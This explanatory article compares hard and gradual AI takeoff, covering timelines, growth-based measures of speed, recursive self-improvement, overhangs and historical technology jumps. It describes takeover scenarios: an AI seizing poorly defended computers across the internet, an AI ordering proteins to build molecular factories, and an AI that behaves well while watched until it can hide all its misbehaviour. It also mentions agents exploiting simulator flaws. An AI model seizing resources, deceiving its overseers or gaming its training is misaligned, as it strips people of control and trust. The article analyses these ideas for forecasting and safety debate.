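# Hard or gradual takeoff after general AI, and whether training in virtual worlds could shorten the path

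## What takeoff means and how its speed is measured

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the transition from general AI to superintelligence. General AI (often AGI, for artificial general intelligence) can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at about human level or better. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Proposed durations for takeoff range from minutes to centuries. AI systems can practise in simulated worlds as well as in the real one, and some researchers think this could bring the later stages sooner, though this is disputed.

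Takeoff is the period between general AI and superintelligence, and the shorter it is, the faster the takeoff. A timeline is a forecast of when general AI will arrive. Someone can consistently expect an early arrival and a slow takeoff, with general AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2060, or a late arrival and a fast takeoff, with general AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later.

The two lengths may still depend on each other, though the direction is not obvious. *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023), a modelling study for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that for a given difficulty of building general AI, a faster takeoff goes with a later start, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up AI development. By contrast, *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, says that people who expect a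 slow takeoff probably also expect a longer wait before it. Both can be right, because Davidson holds the difficulty fixed, whereas a person who thinks AI research is hard will tend to expect takeoff to both start and finish later.

### Where the passage begins and ends

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so the term covers parts of manual jobs as well as office work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding second by second how to move, and only the movement itself is excluded.

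*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and its authors checked, lists eight definitions of general AI. They include OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work", a match for the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and the ability to automate nearly all of AI research. The choice of definition can move forecast dates by decades. In a 2023 survey that the report cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

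A mild definition of general AI also makes the measured takeoff longer. If the term means a system that handles most office tasks passably, general AI arrives early, while superintelligence is still a long way off. A more demanding definition shortens the gap. Cotra suspects that many of the people with the very shortest timelines are forecasting the mild version, which makes them seem to expect a slower takeoff than they do. The endpoint is also unsettled, because nobody has fixed how far beyond human ability a superintelligence has to be. Davidson uses the first year in which the world could run 10 billion general AIs as a stand-in for the point where their combined cognitive abilities significantly exceed humanity's.

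### Clock time and world output

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds. As Kokotajlo summarises them in a note for the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

The older terms "hard" and "soft" divide the timescales differently. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the online forum where much of this debate took place, defines a hard takeoff as one lasting minutes, days or months and a soft takeoff as one lasting years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and hard by LessWrong's. A hard takeoff is also abrupt and local, meaning that it happens in one place without the rest of the world taking part. According to the page, a takeoff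 might be soft because the learning algorithm demands too much of the available hardware, or because the AI depends on feedback from the real world, which arrives only as fast as real events happen.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth rather than calendar time. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, then, AI has a large effect on the economy for some years before it has an overwhelming one. The transition would still not be gentle, because output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, which is faster than any worldwide growth a living person has seen. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes more than two decades.

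Davidson restates the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. When he wrote, his best guess was that a couple of ratios would be 3 or 4 and the following ones slightly below 2, but he gave a better than 20% chance that one would exceed 8.

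In the estimates Davidson used, the doublings that ended in 1820, 1870 and 1913 were each 2.4 to 2.7 times as fast as the one before, so even industrialisation stayed well below his threshold for a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output for any doubling more than four times faster than all earlier ones and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, when no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Records from those millennia are so sparse that the earlier case rests partly on extrapolation. Economic acceleration of this kind may therefore have precedents, though over thousands of years.

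### Speed, suddenness and impact

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity. Speed is how quickly capability rises, and continuity is how well earlier trends would have predicted the rise. All four combinations are possible. A takeoff would be fast and continuous if capability doubled in a year, then in a month, then in a week, as earlier trends had predicted. It would be slow and discontinuous if capability stayed flat for years and jumped whenever a laboratory found a new method. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the fast, continuous case with Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours but skiing down is still dangerous.

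CeSIA also associates slow takeoffs with linear or exponential growth, and fast ones with growth at an ever-rising rate. This does not fit Christiano's test, in which doubling times shrink in slow takeoffs too. His test distinguishes slow from fast takeoffs by whether the intermediate doublings happen.

AI's capabilities and its impact can also grow at different speeds. Davidson calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff, and describes how either could be faster. Regulation or safety concerns might keep powerful systems out of the economy for decades, so that a fast rise in capabilities has a slow effect. Impact could also grow faster than capabilities if firms adopt better systems with less delay than earlier ones.

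The RAND report distinguishes three dates: when a capability first exists, when people regularly use it, and when society measurably changes. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying that figure to AI, because software spreads through the internet almost immediately and a capable system might help with its own adoption.

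Output figures can also hide a change in capability because cognitive labour alone can raise output only so far. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of it raises output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stay the same. Davidson thinks impact is probably the more important question, but that his model predicts capability better. He warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities do.

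Eliezer Yudkowsky is a prominent advocate of the hard-takeoff view. In an exchange transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expects world output to stay close to its usual trend until a superintelligent system abruptly ends the world. Christiano's test would class that as a fast takeoff, but only in retrospect, and an economist would see no warning in the quarterly figures.

Cotra's essay measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, spacecraft and robots, which falls between capability and output. The measure is how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into one calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028. On the fast view, AI first improves itself in software for some months while physical technology changes little, and then centuries of invention follow in months or less. On the slow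 view, the feedback also needs robots and factories, so physical change appears earlier and builds over several years.

### One takeoff under six measures

In one hypothetical takeoff, a laboratory reaches general AI and then, 18 months later, superintelligence. World output grows at its usual 3% a year until the last few weeks, when growth accelerates sharply as the new system starts to build things.

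| Measure | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock | Moderate | 18 months falls under "months or years" |
| LessWrong's hard and soft | Borderline | Longer than most people mean by months, yet local and hidden as in a hard takeoff |
| Christiano's output test | Fast | Four years at 3% add about 13%, so no four-year doubling comes first |
| Planned Obsolescence's physical technology | Fast | Little physical change until the end, then a burst |
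| CeSIA's continuity | Undecided | Depends on whether capability followed a predictable curve inside the laboratory |
| Davidson's main metric | None | It times the rise from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, which ends at general AI |

The last row often causes confusion because people who quote "Davidson's takeoff speed" can mean different periods. Davidson's headline measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for them in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that an organisation could do it within a year if it tried. Most of what he calls takeoff is therefore the approach to general AI. In his summary of the work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he separately estimates that the next period, after general AI, would take under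 a year unless humanity chooses to go slower.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, argues that the example of an economy standing still beside a working general AI is quite natural. If AI's share of the economy starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, total output barely moves until that share becomes large, and then it moves very quickly. A reply under the post, apparently by Christiano himself, works out how much faster AI output has to grow. In the simplest case, AI output just adds to human output, which is counted as 1. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output also reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output climbed from almost nothing to 1. Together with ordinary human growth, that already doubled the total, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead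 grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Apart from ordinary growth, the previous four years added only that eighth, so the takeoff is fast, even though AI output grows at a steady rate in both cases.

In real economies, though, people and AI systems can produce more together than they would separately. That would make the gains arrive earlier and the takeoff slower on this test. Another comment under the post describes this effect as small enough to ignore, while the reply describes it as substantial. The reply also raises the chance of a fast takeoff on the output test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but gives a sudden leap to superintelligence a chance below 10%. Most of the probability of a fast takeoff had been in cases that only just count as fast. A forecaster can therefore consider a fast takeoff more likely while considering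 the scenario most people associate with the term less likely.

The labels all concern how much time society has to react. A hard takeoff is too fast for society to adjust while it is happening, whether it takes minutes or months. A gradual takeoff has no sudden jump, and weaker systems change the world before stronger ones arrive. By these definitions, the 18-month case is closer to a hard takeoff, mainly because nobody outside the laboratory had anything to react to.

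### Learning by trial, in reality and in simulation

LessWrong's second cause of a soft takeoff, real-time feedback, matters because of how AI systems acquire skills. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a score. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. A robot arm's score might depend on whether it picked up a cup, while the score for a language model that writes software might be the share of automatic tests the program passes. The agent can learn without being shown the right action, but someone has to supply the situations and a reliable way to score its actions.

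The number of trials an agent needs to learn a skill depends on its sample efficiency, which is how much it learns from a given amount of experience. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 trials to learn a skill, and each trial lasts a day. Working alone, it would take about 27 years. An agent a hundred times more sample-efficient would need 100 trials and finish in a little over three months. If a general AI still had much to learn from events this slow, its sample efficiency could determine whether takeoff takes months or decades.

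The other way to save time is to run trials faster, using simulation. A simulated environment is a program that takes the agent's action and computes what happens next, so the agent can practise without using the real thing. It may be a virtual world with rooms, objects and approximate physics, a game, or a working copy of an office program with tasks to complete. It may also be a world model, a system trained on past data to predict the result of an action. A robot that tries a ten-second grasp around the clock gets 8,640 attempts a day. A thousand simulated copies running at ten times normal speed get 86 million, with no risk of damaging the robot. This is the basis for the claim that simulation could lift the real-time limit.

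An agent trained in a simulator learns the simulator's mistakes along with its rules, and it may exploit a flaw in the physics as readily as it learns to grasp. When a skill works worse in reality than in simulation, researchers call the difference a sim-to-real gap, or transfer gap. Computing power also limits simulated training, since a detailed simulation can run slower than the events it imitates. These constraints apply both before and after general AI, though the earlier systems have patchy abilities and the later ones could help write their own simulators.

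## The case for a hard takeoff

An AI system that can write its own simulators could probably also improve the algorithms that train it. The case for a hard takeoff starts from that ability and mainly concerns the period after general AI. It has five premises:

1. General AI can do AI research, since research is cognitive work.
2. A developer can copy the system and run it faster than people think.
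3. The gains feed back into the researcher, so each system brings more ability to designing its successor than its own designers had.
4. Returns do not fall off faster than the researcher improves. Good ideas may become harder to find, but the system gets better at finding them at least as quickly.
5. All this can happen inside one developer before anyone else adjusts.

The claims about returns and about a single developer attract the most objections. Even with millions of automated researchers, takeoff could be gradual if good ideas run short or if many firms get such researchers at about the same time.

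### From one better machine to many

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

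The conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first, which the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that the design step repeats, with one AI creating a second, the second a third, and so on. The second is that the gains hold up from step to step. If the first redesign adds ten points of ability, the next five and the next two and a half, the total gain never passes twenty points. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), calls this second assumption the "proportionality thesis". It holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

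Good assumed a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, which Yudkowsky considers far above the minimum for starting an intelligence explosion. A system about as good as a competent AI researcher might be enough, so the modern argument begins at general AI or a little before it.

### Copies and speed

Once a developer has trained a system, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Suppose, for illustration, that a cluster performs 2×10^20 operations a second and that one copy thinking at human speed needs 10^15. The cluster can then run 200,000 copies. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so copies that never stopped would work as many hours as about 876,000 people. The developer could instead run 2,000 copies at a hundred times human speed, and each would do a century of thinking in a year.

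Nobody knows how much computation each copy would need, and the number of copies depends heavily on it. The same cluster could run only 2,000 human-speed copies at 10^17 operations a second each, but 20 million at 10^13. The estimate also assumes the whole cluster runs copies, which leaves no chips for experiments.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of an AI research workforce by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a language model generates, rather than by guessing how many operations a mind needs. It estimates that OpenAI alone could generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives a workforce of 20 million,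 or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research.

To judge how much so many researchers would speed up progress, Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the opposite. If there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This comparison is persuasive for changes near the present scale, but less so for a jump from thousands of researchers to millions, who may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

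Copying minds or running them faster also doesn't improve the quality of their thinking. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which minds do the same thinking faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which they think better. If a whole simulated society sped up, its members would notice no difference, although people outside would see it speed up.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. Likewise, a thousand scientists who have read a field's papers between them are no match for one mind that has read them all and can connect them directly. Yudkowsky later wrote that people running at higher speed would not be superintelligences, and that he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed. So although copying could give a developer an enormous research staff very soon after general AI, the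 case for a hard takeoff still depends on that staff finding better designs.

### How gains feed back into the researcher

Yudkowsky's 2008 post compares an AI improving itself to reinvesting interest. If a $100 bond pays 10% a year, an owner who keeps the interest in a drawer has $600 after 50 years, while one who buys more bonds with it has about $11,700. Human researchers have improved their tools and knowledge, but they have never been able to use those gains to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms could make the equivalent improvements to itself.

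Reinvestment alone does not produce a hard takeoff, because compound interest has a constant doubling time. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that when a system improves its own ability to improve, progress is likely either to stall, because each gain fails to bring further gains, or to run away. For progress to be smooth on a human timescale, the difficulty of further improvement would have to rise at almost exactly the right rate. He thinks this is unlikely and calls it the "soft takeoff keyhole".

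One reader commented on the post that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, so the equation is consistent with both a slow and a fast takeoff. Another asked how he could consider a six-month takeoff unlikely while denying that anyone could calculate the course of one. Yudkowsky replied that estimating the size of the gap an asteroid would have to pass through to hit Earth is a different problem from predicting its exact path. His answer works only if the possible takeoff speeds are spread over a much wider range than the one people would call gradual. He gives reasons to expect that, but no measurement.

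His 2013 report restates the question using a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each return takes to arrive as well as how large it is.

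Yudkowsky describes three futures in these terms. With k below 1, each gain in intelligence takes exponentially more effort, and AI progress stalls. With k slightly above 1, AI systems join the economy and growth accelerates gradually, a position he tentatively attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate. The third future, a hard takeoff, requires k well above 1 and very short delays.

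The delays explain why the argument concentrates on software. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% every hour. Reinvested for a year, the hourly return multiplies the stake more than 6,000 times. An AI with a choice would therefore rewrite code before it built chip factories. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* separates the software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or expands chip production. Chan and colleagues note that hardware gains usually require years of manufacturing and construction, while a developer can use improved software almost immediately.

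### Whether improvement gets too hard

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* models the rate at which intelligence rises as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows as the system becomes more intelligent.

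Suppose the first improvement after the crossover takes 12 months, and every improvement doubles optimisation power. If recalcitrance rises by half each time, the next improvements take 9 months, then just under 7, then about 5. If recalcitrance triples instead, they take 18 months and then 27. In both cases the system keeps getting smarter and harder to improve, but takeoff speeds up only if recalcitrance grows more slowly than optimisation power.

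Yudkowsky draws his evidence from human evolution. Natural selection does not seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', so human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware either. He argues that if natural selection could make steady progress through random mutation, without foresight, a researcher that was itself getting smarter should make faster and faster progress.

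He adds that people are far from the best possible design. Most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they write software with brains that evolved for other work. He sees no reason why building minds should become sharply harder just above the human level.

This makes it plausible that abilities well above the human level are possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could reach them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the most impressive gains all come from a single species, and in his 2008 post he allows that the comparison may not apply at all to machines that programmers build. We also can't use the history of the brain to estimate how many experiments or how much computing power each improvement to an AI would need.

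### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of hardware or data that existing methods use poorly and a new method can exploit immediately. If there is one when general AI arrives, part of the takeoff can happen without new hardware or data.

In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take another fifty years. It then gets 10,000 times as much hardware, either by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or by renting computing power legally. Even if it uses this hardware so inefficiently that it works only ten times faster, the planned changes will take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement also applies to all the new hardware, so it does more to bring about the next one. By comparison, our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

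The post describes two other overhangs. The first is processing speed. Processors at the time ran two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. If good thinking could run as a sequence of fast steps, discovering how to program it would bring a sudden jump in speed. The second overhang is data. Scientists may not have drawn every conclusion their existing experiments support, in which case a better reasoner could make discoveries without running new ones. That would loosen the real-time limit on learning, but only for questions the existing data can answer.

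Yudkowsky also expected insight to cause a jump in capability. At some point an AI would understand the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it, and it could then improve the methods behind its own design as well as its code.

The hardware example has become the least plausible of these. It requires a breakthrough on a small system while vast computing power is idle or easy to seize. A developer that already uses one of the world's largest clusters cannot suddenly find 10,000 times more computing power. It can still benefit from more efficient software. In the earlier example, halving the computing power each copy needs would let the same machines run 400,000 researchers instead of 200,000.

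Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, partly because of better hardware. They write that even at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

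### Why one developer might pull ahead

A fast feedback loop might run in many companies at once, but the classic hard takeoff also needs one project to get so far ahead that the rest of the world cannot respond. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) disagree in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* about whether this is realistic. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team spent the 1960s building computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team introduced the mouse and hypertext, but it did not overtake other groups and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

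Yudkowsky's answer was a property he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. A better mouse helps an engineer work a little faster without making the engineer smarter, while a better AI design can produce a more capable designer. He thought recursivity and the way early wins make later wins easier together explained why human brains came to dominate the planet and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he could not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

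The strength of the single-developer claim depends on how fast the feedback already is. If a leader four months ahead of its nearest rival starts to progress at ten times today's pace, it will have made forty months' worth of today's progress by the time the rival reaches the same starting point. If that is enough to reach superintelligence, the rival is too late. But if superintelligence is still a year away, the rival has time to start its own acceleration, copy the leader's methods or hire its staff, and governments have time to notice.

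Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that these systems could automate a substantial share of research without outsiders seeing it. Unless somebody told them, outsiders would have less time to adjust, whether one developer was involved or several.

A hard takeoff also requires an AI in a data centre to gain power in the outside world. In Yudkowsky's 2013 report, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. From then on, what happens depends largely on the AI's own aims. Yudkowsky estimated that the AI would take anywhere from seconds to years to reach superintelligence after sustained self-improvement began.

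Part of the story has since come true. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the structures of most proteins without general intelligence or runaway self-improvement. It is still unclear whether a much more capable system could turn such knowledge into working factories in days, since it would still have to run physical experiments.

### The argument in 2026

Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Several of the group work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know the subject unusually well but also have a stake in it. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They expect AI systems to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development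 within a few years.

They are less confident about what follows. They call a software-driven explosion a "coherent pathway" that fits the existing evidence, though that evidence is preliminary, sometimes mixed and often indirect. They examine each possible obstacle in turn.

| Possible obstacle | Chan and colleagues' judgement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Would probably not prevent an explosion | The estimates rest on limited data and simple models |
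| Computing power for experiments | Mixed evidence | Whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs |
| Data | Depends on the field; AI research can produce its own quick feedback | How far this extends to fields such as biology |
| Tasks that resist automation | Need not prevent an explosion if automation moves fast enough | Which tasks these are, and how much they hold up the rest |
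| Slow processes | No direct evidence | Whether developers can work around training runs of three months or more |

The entry on diminishing returns has changed since 2013 because researchers now have measurements of AI progress as well as the history of the brain. They use these measurements to estimate r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation.

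In two of the three areas, however, the range of uncertainty extends below 1, where progress would fade. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so gains attributed to better software may have come from more hardware. A software-only takeoff would not have that hardware growth.

In the same calculation, progress starts quite slowly. The first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If superintelligence needed all nine doublings, the takeoff would last about 17 months, longer than the "minutes to months" of a hard takeoff. If two or three were enough, it would take less than a year. Nobody knows how many doublings separate general AI from superintelligence, and the calculation does not depend on that number.

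Chan and colleagues warn that a modest lead could become decisive, but they don't claim that one developer would leave all others behind. They also allow that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

The acceleration might also begin before general AI. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research earlier than most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. In that case, the feedback would first shorten the path to general AI, and some of it would happen before takeoff, as usually defined.

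CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that observers disagree about whether Good's feedback loop has already begun. Some see its early stages in today's AI-assisted research, while others compare the use of AI to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. A better estimate would require knowing how companies divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers, but most of those figures are available only inside the companies.

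## The case for a gradual takeoff

Most people who expect a gradual takeoff agree that AI systems will do AI research and that progress will then speed up. They disagree with the hard-takeoff view mainly about the period before superintelligence. Christiano made this point in the 2018 essay that introduced his output test. A slow takeoff, in his sense, means AI changes the world more and sooner, because weaker systems already have large effects.

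Yudkowsky disputed the word "sooner" in his 2021 line-by-line response to the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He replied that gradualists usually expect superintelligence later than he does, so AI's impact comes early only relative to superintelligence, not relative to the present day. On a graph of both views, the gradual curve would start to climb shortly before the fast one peaked, and would peak later.

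A gradual takeoff can still be quick. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from 20% to 100% of human jobs, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Hanson, who argued the gradualist side in 2008, thought the world economy might double every month or even every week if the next economic revolution sped up growth as much as farming and industry had. He expected this growth to spread across the whole economy instead of starting inside one project.

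### Many small innovations

Hanson argues that technology usually improves through many small advances, which different people make and others soon copy, buy or learn about from new staff. A company that tries to get far ahead therefore has to out-innovate everyone else combined. If it also keeps its methods secret, it gives up much of what it could gain by trading with the others.

Suppose a year's progress in AI consists of 1,000 improvements, each of which makes systems 0.1% better. Together they make systems 2.7 times as good. A laboratory that keeps 100 of them to itself, while everyone shares the other 900, finishes the year with systems only about 10% better than its rivals'. But if a single discovery produces the whole gain, the laboratory that makes it finishes with systems 2.7 times as good as its rivals'. Hanson's conclusion holds if AI progress comes from many small improvements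 and laboratories can't keep them secret for long.

He also doubted that one simple method lies behind intelligence. He thought a capable mind needs a large stock of specific knowledge and specialised skills, which take time to build up. Yudkowsky thinks GPT-3, an early large language model, refuted this by learning a wide range of tasks just from training on text. As a counterexample on sharing, he cites AlphaFold 2, which shocked protein researchers even after they had seen the first AlphaFold. He says most of its ideas had precedents scattered around the field, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

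GPT-3 is good evidence that one method can work for many tasks. AlphaFold 2 is weaker evidence that one company could get far ahead of the rest of the AI industry, because protein folding was a much smaller field with fewer well-funded competitors.

Hanson's prediction that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains also looks unlikely now. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. But Hanson's point about small, shared innovations doesn't depend on uploads, and Christiano built on it when he became the leading gradualist.

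### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already made very strange.

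The second step relies on investors seeking profit. Suppose a developer could raise $10 billion to train a system capable of taking over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have justified spending $5 billion on a less capable system that would transform the economy, because it would have earned six months of enormous profits. A large gap in capability between one system and the next would mean that investors had passed up these profits. Rival powers have a similar incentive to spend less, earlier, on a smaller military advantage.

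Christiano uses the same reasoning against several proposed causes of a sudden jump. One is a missing insight that turns a weak system into a general one. He replies that past AI applications have depended relatively little on single insights. If generality is very useful, designers will also accept a slow or expensive system to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. Another is self-improvement, but he expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He also doesn't expect a leap when the last person leaves an automated process, because by then people will be adding only modestly to its output and won't be a bottleneck.

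Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that their effects must be nearly as large as the final system's. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. He points out that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and had a tenth of its transactions, and that no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

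These examples come from unusual markets. A currency or an online marketplace becomes more valuable as more people use it, which helps the leader get further ahead, but an AI that writes software is useful to its first customer even if nobody else uses it.

His example of an AI hiding its actions is harder to answer. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would behave well and give them no small disaster to learn from. An only slightly more capable AI could hide everything, and so could misbehave. Self-improvement could have a similar threshold, as in his comparison with a nuclear reactor.

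Yudkowsky offers these cases to show that the second step can fail, not that it must. They don't remove the incentive to build profitable intermediate systems, but a company could earn a great deal from such a system without anyone learning how its successor would behave.

### How often technologies have jumped

Historical data can show how often a technology has jumped ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured these jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken a century at the earlier rate, so it came 95 years early.

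The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of at least ten years. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large, and 39 were large. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend, which is hard to tell when records are sparse or noisy. Only 14 of the large jumps were robust, and ten events produced those 14.

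The sizes varied enormously, and some famous inventions produced no jump on the measures that AI Impacts checked.

| Development | Measure | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 years |
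| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 years |
| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | None above ten years |
| AlexNet, a neural network, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | None above ten years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | None above ten years |

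Of the 38 trends examined in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this figure as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar technologies. Grace estimates that these jumps supplied about 14% of all progress in the average trend. She came to think that jumps were more common than she had supposed, though still not very common.

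Some of the details favour Christiano. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while other measures averaged 0.7. This fits his expectation that progress is smoother in the things people care about most, but Grace lists the effect of deliberate effort as a question still to check. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, contained no substantial jumps, though she notes that two is not very many.

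The first transatlantic flight shows how gradual improvement can produce the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner six years later. It could not fly anywhere near the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, so it had no effect on the record for the crossing. Aeroplanes then gained speed and range for 16 years. When one finally flew far enough, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, and all the earlier gains in speed showed up in the record at once. An AI might likewise improve for years at parts of a job and have little effect until it can do the whole job.

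Someone tracking both speed and range could have foreseen the Atlantic record, but nuclear weapons were harder to foresee. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Grace suggests several possible reasons for the jump, including a newly discovered source of energy, a very large research programme and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material.

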